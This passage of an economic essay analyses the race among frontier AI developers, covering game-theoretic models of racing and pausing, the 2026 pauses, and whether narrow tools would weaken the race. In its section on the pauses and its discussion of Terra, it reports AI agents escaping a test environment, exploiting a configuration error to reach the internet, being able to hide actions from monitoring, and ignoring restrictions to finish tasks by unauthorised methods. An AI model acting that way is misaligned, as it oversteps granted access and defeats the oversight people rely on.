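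Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger reason to go first. Suppose a player believes that its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. It then expects to lose 150 if the rival deploys, so it would rather deploy its own AI even if that AI had no commercial value. Tan calls the difference a "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have justified speeding up by claiming to be more careful than others.

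Tan proposes two remedies that change the developers' payoffs. One is a large deposit that the first developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, so that the deployer alone bears the loss. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from the disaster, which Tan admits is impossible when the disaster is global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is almost as good as coming first. In the example above, competition would cause premature deployment unless the loser received about 48 per cent of the value.

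### Whether rivals would stop together

The racing argument usually treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this. In a coordination game, each side would rather stop if it knew the other would stop too, and doubt about the other side prevents a pause. The situation Hassabis and Amodei described at Davos was a coordination game.

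Fudenberg and Koh show that the same two firms can race regardless of each other at one time and prefer to stop together at another. In their model, each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does, while the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still. If that month carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the industry, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance exceeds 3 per cent, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival also stops.

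If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by the point where each would want to stop if its rival did. Neither needs to be generous, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and follow. The argument assumes that stopping is permanent. The outcome may still be unsafe, because the firms go at least as far as a monopolist would.

The argument fails under secrecy, because if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, the rival gains little from the firm's eventual response. There are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

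Better information doesn't always help, because faster detection also reduces what a developer loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. At middling levels of trust, an initial increase in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop. *Racing to the precipice* also warns that risk rises as teams learn more about each other, since teams that can see how close the race is may cut more safety to win it. The two results concern different kinds of information, though, and a developer could let outsiders verify that it had paused training without revealing how capable its models were.

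### What one developer can achieve alone

In the simple contest, one developer slowing down alone helps very little, because the others spend more in response. If one of the four developers left, the other three would each raise their spending from $187.5 billion to about $222 billion. Total spending would fall by 11 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent it would fall if they kept their spending the same.

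Models of the race that include a shared danger are more encouraging. The Chicago economists find that when one developer credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, because a safer race is worth more to everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with numbers for three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing to devote to making its models more capable. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

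If one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas a rule that bound all three would reduce it to 6 per cent. One developer acting alone therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would. Whether rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with what every developer gets anyway, and in Gan's main example they don't respond to small amounts of restraint.

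Gan also tries to separate the causes of racing by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer should accept it. Under a rule common to all developers, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, which reflects impatience alone. A racing developer demands 8.3 per cent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, ignoring the harm to rivals for 0.5, and fear of losing the prize to them for 7.5.

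Gan's assumptions are much of the reason those numbers attribute nearly all of the race to competition for the prize. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their computing into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The shares also depend on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. Without the contest, developers would put 0.33 per cent of their computing into research. With the contest, but with each developer counting the full danger of its own research, they would put in 3.1 per cent. The figure reaches 50 per cent only when developers both compete for the prize and discount the danger, because the two effects multiply each other.

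Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers, so it can't be used to estimate how much current demand speeds developers up. It does show how developers respond to the size of the prize. If the prize fell from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, with everything else unchanged, research's share of computing would fall from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. That is a much larger response than in the simple contest, where spending falls only in proportion to the prize. Halving the research share in Gan's model delays arrival by only about four months, because a developer that waits has more chips later.

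Anthropic's Jared Kaplan defended dropping the company's promise to pause alone by arguing that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In Gan's model and the Chicago model, pausing alone would help somewhat. Kaplan could reply that Anthropic would also lose its influence over the rest of the industry, which neither model includes. Semafor also reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a significant lead could pause for a while without losing its place, so requiring a lead makes most sense for a company that cares about its ranking.

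### The pauses of 2026

For much of 2026, developers offered to slow down together, but the only pause in training the most advanced models was one that OpenAI began alone and then repeated.

| Month | Developer | What it did or offered | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone if safeguards fell short | Yes, it would no longer stop regardless of them |
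| June | Anthropic | Supported a pause in AI development | Yes, in several countries |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its newest models | No |
| September | Anthropic | Promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | No |
| September | Anthropic | Proposed that the industry slow its pace | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | No |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |

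In its June proposal, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms. Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely because three of the main developers were planning to sell shares to the public.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside each developer, then industry coordination on how fast to advance, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta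 had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic kept the same condition in the prospectus it filed in October. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit the evaluators but considers the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" useless unless the whole industry takes part. The prospectus deserves some weight because in it Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might agree to slow down. But Anthropic also assured them that it would not fall behind by choice.

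OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the main pause lasted two weeks and its largest planned training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra six days later.

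In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

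OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before announcing it on 23 October. Any competitor that had paused in response to OpenAI's pause would have spent those weeks waiting while OpenAI trained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay makes stopping hard. Real pauses are harder still, because a developer can restart whenever it likes.

The September pause lasted less than two weeks. If the leading developers are about four months ahead of open models, it used up roughly a tenth of that lead. The pause is evidence that a developer will accept a small competitive loss without any promise from its rivals, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a large one. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter that included both pauses, so sales did not visibly suffer.

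OpenAI also had private reasons to stop. It had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them might sue or take their business elsewhere. In Tan's terms, this cost fell on the developer that caused the accident, so it did not cancel out. Tan expects that limited disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter racing, because they leave the prize intact. OpenAI's return to training within weeks fits that prediction better than the pauses do.

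OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is just as hard to interpret. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a model to offer customers. Most businesses would not want an agent that exceeded its permissions, so a developer that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research.

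### What an offer to slow down reveals

A developer that sincerely offers to slow down if its rivals do is admitting that it is racing, because it would move more slowly without them. It would have no reason to make this offer if it were driven only by customer demand, or by a desire to build AGI as soon as possible regardless of what others do.

The offer is much weaker evidence about the prize. In the earlier illustration, each of the four developers spends $187.5 billion for a one-in-four chance at $1,000 billion, so it expects to gain $62.5 billion. If all four halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would expect to gain about $156 billion. Anyone in a contest would like everyone to spend less on it, so a developer interested only in selling software would welcome this agreement, as would one that wanted to rule the world.

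The same numbers show why developers distrust such agreements. If three developers kept their promise, the fourth could secretly raise its spending to about $249 billion, win 47 per cent of the time and expect to gain about $221 billion. A company can therefore sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race hard until somebody can check what the others are doing.

A joint slowdown could even suit a developer that mainly wanted to serve its existing customers. Gan's common rule moves computing power from research to customers, and Anthropic has been short of computing power to sell. But if the rule left out open models and Chinese developers, they would catch up within months, and Anthropic's premium prices would be hard to maintain. Its insistence on including several countries therefore protects its business as well as the public. According to the Harris School's summary, companies may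 similarly support regulation because common rules relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

Competitors who agree to restrain their work may also break antitrust law. Gan argues that the law could treat standards for research and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The White House accord does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model its signatories gain as much from racing as before.

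A freeze preserves the current ranking, so it is more attractive to leaders than to companies trying to catch up. Anthropic was the most valuable AI developer when it proposed a pause in June, so its offer is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than the same offer would be from a company in fifth place. Musk's company was further behind, but his endorsement was only three words on social media and required no sacrifice. Meta was also behind, and its chief executive did not see the need for a freeze.

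## Whether narrow tools would weaken the race

Rival developers find it hard to agree on a slower pace and harder to check that the others are keeping to it. An alternative is to shrink what they are competing for. If hospitals, banks and factories could buy excellent narrow tools, they would need general agents less, and developers would have less reason to hurry towards AGI. A sceptic could agree that such tools would be useful and still expect the race to go on, for three reasons:

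1. Narrow tools can meet most practical needs.
2. Meeting those needs removes only customer demand as a driver of racing.
3. The remaining drivers are enough to sustain the race.

To test this argument, I assume that the tools exist and work as designed, which is generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can't make AI systems docile just by wanting to, because systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents. If they are right, some of the tools would become the kind of system they were meant to replace.

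### What counts as a tool

AlphaFold is the usual example of what narrow tools can do. DeepMind has released AlphaFold's predictions of the shapes of about 200 million proteins, but biologists still decide which proteins matter and what to do about them.

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts, so he would keep developing systems that lack at least one of the three. A chess program is very good at only one thing, a self-driving car acts alone but only on the road, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but a person decides what to do with each answer. He thinks systems with these limits could transform medicine, science and education.

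In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly argued that general intelligence need not belong to a single agent, since a large collection of AI services could together cover every task. Someone building a house might use one service to draw up plans, another to estimate costs and a third to check the building rules, then choose among the results. Drexler was writing before large language models became the standard starting point for AI products. Companies now train one general model and adapt it to thousands of tasks, so a legal assistant and a coding tool that look like separate services may both help pay for the same frontier training run.

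Bengio and colleagues propose building broad AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could estimate the chance that a new drug causes liver damage, for example, but it would not run the trial or have any goal that the answer could serve.

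These proposals define tools differently, which affects both how many needs the tools could meet and whether they would weaken the race. Strictly narrow tools could take sales from frontier developers, but they would meet fewer needs. Tool AI in Aguirre's sense would meet more needs because it includes general-purpose models and coding assistants, but frontier developers already sell those. If every company switched from general agents to this kind of Tool AI, much of the money would move from one OpenAI product to another. To weaken the race by drawing customers away, tools would have to be broad enough to satisfy those customers, and companies other than the frontier developers would have to be able to build them.

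Narrow tools could also be expensive to build for a small market. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* points out that firms struggle to recover the high upfront cost of AI unless they can use it widely. A tool that costs $10 million to develop and has 200 possible buyers must earn $50,000 from each to break even. A frontier developer can serve the same 200 buyers by adapting a model it has already paid for. Assuming that narrow tools exist therefore leaves out who would pay for them.

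### Why customers might still want agents

The independent researcher Gwern has made the best-known case against relying on tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, summarises it as the claim that agents inherently outperform tools. Gwern's argument is partly economic, because a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, and people are slow and expensive. For example, a trading program that asked permission for every trade would lose to one that traded without asking.

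His other reason is that agents can become more intelligent. A system that can take actions can choose which data to learn from, which calculation to try next and when to stop, whereas one that only answers questions is limited to what people give it.

One reply to Gwern is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, so an agent is a thin layer on top of a very capable tool. This was more convincing before developers began training models to reason through many steps. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) dates that change to December 2024, when OpenAI released its first full reasoning model. The study covers 100 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that customers increasingly used models as parts of larger automated systems. Many of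 these systems may do fairly limited jobs, however. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z produced the study, and both gain when people use more AI.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI may not strictly need to be an agent to exceed human performance, but predicts that economic pressure to reduce human oversight will push developers towards autonomy anyway.

Suppose, for example, that an accounts department has ten clerks who each cost $60,000 a year. A tool that reads invoices halves the work and saves $300,000 a year. An agent that also chases missing paperwork, queries errors and pays suppliers leaves one clerk and saves $540,000. For a company that already has the tool, the agent is worth another $240,000 a year. The tool has removed a little over half of the demand for the agent, but what remains is still well worth competing for.

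In the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what drives the race, Aguirre gives much the same explanation of why companies want AGI in particular. He argues that tools can make workers more productive, but only AGI can replace them one for one. He thinks customers will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee but not for a productivity tool. His claim about productivity tools looks wrong, because employers already spend up to $1,500 a month on their heaviest users of Claude Code, and those programmers still have jobs. His claim about replacement is a serious problem for his own proposal, because if the largest profits come from replacing people, companies that built only tools to help people would leave those profits for someone else to pursue.

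Sytsma tried to estimate how much growth an economy would give up by using only AI tools. In his "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive. In his "Agent World", AI can do their jobs by itself, and copies of it can join the research workforce. He simulated both from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying the uncertain assumptions. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A steady lead of 3.8 points would only about double an economy in 20 years, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth must have raised the 3.6 average considerably.

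Some of this gap follows from how Sytsma set up the model, as he acknowledges. Population growth limits research in Tool World by definition, and Agent World assumes that developers have solved the safety problems. Tools also add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth on average, which seems low for a world with a tool like AlphaFold in every field.

Agent World's growth advantage reached 25 points or more when agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, while partial automation added much less. Tools for invoices and scans would not provide those gains. So although narrow tools may be able to handle most of the tasks businesses pay for today, they would probably capture a smaller share of the money people expect AI to earn.

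### How lost sales would reach the laboratories

If narrow tools did take customers from frontier developers, the other drivers of the race could weaken too, because developers depend on customers for some of the things that sustain those drivers. The sceptic, by contrast, treats customer demand as a separate driver that a policy could remove while leaving the others intact.

The most obvious way narrow tools could weaken the race is by reducing the money companies have for research. If such tools had halved Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, along with its costs of serving and winning customers, the company would have had about $5.4 billion left after those costs. That would not have covered the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on research computing, let alone the researchers' salaries.

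Losing customers could still increase research at first. If half of Anthropic's paying customers had left in those six months, they would have freed about $1.2 billion worth of computing, most of which the company had to pay for anyway. That would have been enough to increase its research computing by a fifth. Research would slow only later, when Anthropic decided how many chips to order next.

Some users also cost developers more than they bring in. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. OpenAI now earns some advertising revenue from the rest, but a good free tool that drew away millions of people who use ChatGPT to check spelling or translate menus might still save it money.

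Expected demand probably supports more of the spending on AI than current sales do, because developers and cloud companies are spending far ahead of sales. If investors came to believe that narrow tools would do most of the office work they had expected agents to do, they would lower their forecasts and provide less money. Narrow tools could therefore weaken expected demand a great deal, and the sceptic's argument is wrong if it assumes they wouldn't affect it.

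Investors could react the opposite way. If tools made routine work cheap, the remaining profits would be in work that only a more general agent could do, and some investors might put more money into building one. Some already fund companies that have an AGI mission and nothing to sell, although they have provided much smaller sums.

Developers would also lose information. Customers' use of a model shows where it fails, and some of that use can become training data if customers allow it. This loss is probably modest, because data from another million invoices would teach a model little and developers already generate much of their training data with other models.

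Losing customers could also make recruiting harder. Developers pay researchers partly in shares, so a lower valuation makes their offers less attractive. A scientist who wants to cure a disease might also prefer to work for a toolmaker. But the researchers most committed to AGI would be the least likely to leave, so a smaller staff might be more determined to build it.

### How tools could speed the race up

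Some of the tools that advocates propose would help developers build AGI. One of the three uses that Bengio and colleagues list for their Scientist AI is helping people build superintelligence more safely. Drexler counted AI research among the services that AI could provide. A government that wanted tools to slow the race could try to exclude those that help the AI industry, but software that finds programming errors or improves data centre cooling also has many buyers outside that industry.

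Good narrow tools also make general agents more useful. An agent that helps design drugs, for example, can do more if it can use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Customers with many narrow tools might want an agent to choose among them and pass results from one to another, and that combination can start to resemble the general system the tools were supposed to make unnecessary.

Cheap tools could also increase the total amount of money that people spend on AI. Economists call this rebound, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the idea to the price of using AI models. Total spending is the price multiplied by the quantity bought:

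E = p × Q(p)

If the price falls, total spending rises only if use grows enough to outweigh the lower price. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage increase in use for each 1 per cent cut in price, and rebound in this strong sense requires an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is 2, halving the price quadruples use and doubles spending. If it is 0.5, halving the price raises use by about 41 per cent and cuts spending by about 29 per cent.

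*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* distinguishes two ways AI use can grow. Cheaper AI expands the markets for products that use it, and builders redesign products to use more AI for each job, for example by having an agent check its work three times. The paper calls the second way architectural intensity.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the short-run elasticity at just above 1 and saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would raise total spending by only about 7 per cent. The long-run figure could be higher, because companies need time to redesign their work around cheap AI. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that cheap tools would increase spending enormously.

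A rebound speeds up the race only if it increases the reward for having the most capable model, and there is some evidence that it does. The German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a finding from a later journal version of the same study that firms respond to falling prices by buying better AI as well as cheaper AI. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by how much text they processed, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. However, models at every price were improving, so a customer who always bought the cheapest one would also have ended the year with a more intelligent model.

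### The drivers that would remain

The table takes each driver in turn and supposes that good narrow tools are widely available.

| Driver | Would tools weaken it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Current demand | Partly | Bounded tasks move to tools; jobs that need an agent stay |
| Anticipated demand | Perhaps a great deal | Investors expect smaller sales of office agents |
| AGI prize | A little | Tools already do some of the work AGI would take over |
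| Mission | Hardly | Founders wanted AGI before they had products, but need money to build it |
| Automating AI research | No | Developers are their own customers, and some tools would help them |
| National security | A little | Tools meet some defence needs, but not the fear of a rival's AGI |
| Prestige | Hardly | Tools can win scientific prizes, but leaders still boast about the best general model |
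| Rivalry | Only through the prize | Developers compete less hard for something worth less |

Whether the remaining drivers are enough depends on how fast a race they have to sustain. They would very probably sustain some kind of race. OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing AGI when they had almost no customers, and they would have reason to continue if they lost most of the customers they have now.

The remaining drivers would be much less likely to sustain the present speed if narrow tools took both current customers and the hope of future ones. Established developers could continue for a while on their savings, but most of the money would disappear if there were no demand for general agents.

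Narrow tools would take only part of the demand, and the effect would differ between companies. Google and Meta could pay for research on general AI from their advertising profits even if they earned little from selling it, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not. A successful market for tools might therefore leave fewer, richer companies in the race, and losing a competitor can lead the rest to spend more.

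If narrow tools drew money away from frontier developers, governments could replace some of it, though they have spent little on these developers so far. American success with narrow tools would not reassure an official who feared that China was about to build AGI.

Security concerns could even start a race for narrow tools. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a specific capability short of AGI might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A system that could reliably locate every enemy submarine would be a narrow tool, and no nuclear power would want a rival to have it first.

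### What cheap models have done so far

Nobody has supplied the whole economy with narrow tools, but developers have sold steadily cheaper models for routine work. If meeting routine needs at low cost weakened the race, frontier spending should have grown more slowly as those models spread.

Routine work has become so cheap that losing it would hardly hurt a developer. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the low-cost models from Anthropic and OpenAI, charge 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, processing a million invoices costs $300 if each takes 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to answer. A narrow tool that took over all of a large company's invoices would therefore take little revenue from OpenAI.

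Frontier developers earn more from harder tasks, where prices have followed a different pattern. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, because new reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as non-reasoning models. If cheap models were a good substitute for flagships, their falling prices would probably have pulled flagship prices down too.

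A brief discount on two of OpenAI's cheaper models provides more direct evidence. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that between 27 July and 14 August 2026, daily use on OpenRouter's marketplace rose 5.6-fold for the mid-range model, Terra, and 13.8-fold for the cheapest, Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold. Most of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came from other developers' models rather than from OpenAI's own.

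The discounts did not take customers away from Sol, and they did little to increase demand for it. The two kinds of model seem to serve different needs. But the figures cover less than three weeks on one marketplace, and companies may take longer than that to move important work to a cheaper model.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, puts more pressure on expensive models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanza GPT-6.1 Terra para automatizar oficinas* (2026) gives scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks.

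| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | $3.58 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.0% | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.6% | $2.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | $7.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.2% | $8.82 |

On this test, GPT-6.1 Terra matched Astra at about a seventh of the cost, less than eight weeks after OpenAI began selling Astra. Terra does less well on difficult programming. It solved only about half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, and OpenAI still recommends Sol or Astra for the most complex coding. Customers have also spent most heavily on coding, so Terra threatens the most profitable work less than its other results suggest.

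Terra is a cheap general agent, although the job OpenAI suggests for it, reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software, would suit a narrow tool. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra operates desktop software and has reached the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Infobae, Terra ignored restrictions and finished its task by unauthorised methods in nearly 30 per cent of simulated runs.

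Frontier spending has not slowed as cheap models have spread. Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous six months. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz, a venture investor who expects demand to keep growing, cites Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 and its warning that it would still be short of capacity. Terra is too new to have affected any of these figures, but investors knew about it in November, when they paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked.

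This record supports the sceptic's conclusion that cheap AI for routine work does not by itself slow the race. It is weaker evidence about narrow tools, because most of the cheap models are general and many come from the companies that are racing. When a bank switches from Astra to Terra, OpenAI loses some revenue but keeps the customer. OpenAI presented its July price cuts as part of its mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so it evidently doesn't see cheap models as an alternative to building AGI.

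Open models are a closer test, because the frontier developers usually earn nothing when people use them. They have taken less of the market than their prices would suggest. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi quotes Demirer and colleagues' finding that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence but handled less than 30 per cent of the text. Their share has since grown. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open models have increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

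Developers can respond to that pressure by spending less or by trying harder to build something that cheap models can't match. So far they have mostly tried harder. Cheap competition for routine work may therefore speed up the race, because developers can then make good profits only at the frontier. An outside toolmaker that took over invoice processing could have the same effect.

Companies were selling narrow translation software decades before chatbots existed, yet translation is now one of the standard uses that Aubakirova and colleagues track for general models. The older tools did not keep general models out of their market. But they were often worse than the models that followed, so this case is weak evidence about tools that work as well as the argument supposes.

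### Whether tools could make limits easier to accept

The sceptic's argument is about what tools would do by themselves, but Aguirre never proposed relying on them alone. He wants governments to record how much computing power developers use and to set hard caps on how much anyone can use to train or run a model. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies.

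Aguirre also proposes changing who pays when AI causes harm. A developer whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for damage even if it had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have a "safe harbour" from that rule. If a narrow tool misread a scan, an injured patient might have to prove that its maker had been negligent, whereas the developer of a general agent that made the same mistake would owe compensation regardless. This would make tools more profitable relative to agents without banning either.

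Good tools could help governments adopt such limits and keep them. Tools alone would not stop a developer whose founders want AGI, because it might build AGI without customers. A legal limit could, but a government would struggle to impose one on millions of businesses that relied on general agents and had no alternative. If tools did most of what those businesses needed, the businesses would lose less under the limit and have less reason to fight it. Toolmakers would gain, because the law would hold back their strongest competitors.

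Sytsma calculates that, for a society to be better off forgoing agents until 2045, the benefits his model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's economic output. For a government that valued avoiding an AI catastrophe at 50 years of output, forgoing agents would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Better tools would lower this threshold, because the society would be giving up less.

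Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities of the public want slower AI development and do not want AI that is smarter than people. Surveys of such views rarely measure what people would give up to get what they want. Voters would be more likely to keep supporting a limit on AGI if they could still have AI-designed medicines and good tutoring software than if they had to choose between all of AI and none.

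Governments have limited an industry with the help of substitutes before. In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, came out in support of international limits, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. Most of the substitutes were not yet ready for sale, and DuPont argued that it needed regulation to create a market for them. The substitutes may therefore have depended on the limits more than they helped bring them about. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the owner of a refrigerator doesn't care which chemical cools it, whereas an employer who wants to replace staff would notice the difference between an agent and a tool.

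Terra shows how hard it would be to write the rules. A regulator that granted safe harbours based on advertised purpose might protect an invoice-processing model that can also attack computer networks, so it would have to test what each model can do. Caps on computing would also need constant revision. If a new model can match an older one for a seventh of the cost, part of the saving probably comes from using less computing, so a cap that keeps out dangerous systems this year may let them through next year.

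The toolmakers might also be less helpful allies than proponents expect. Many sell products built on general models, so a cap that hurt OpenAI or Anthropic could raise the toolmakers' costs. Frontier developers also sell cheap models for routine work and could spend the profits on lobbying against limits.

Narrow tools would also do little to help a government trust its rivals. It might accept slower growth at home and still refuse a limit on AGI development because it feared that another country would build AGI in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation and deterrence can influence whether an opponent races. Good tools could reduce what each side gives up by cooperating, but they would not make it easier to check whether the other side was keeping its promises.
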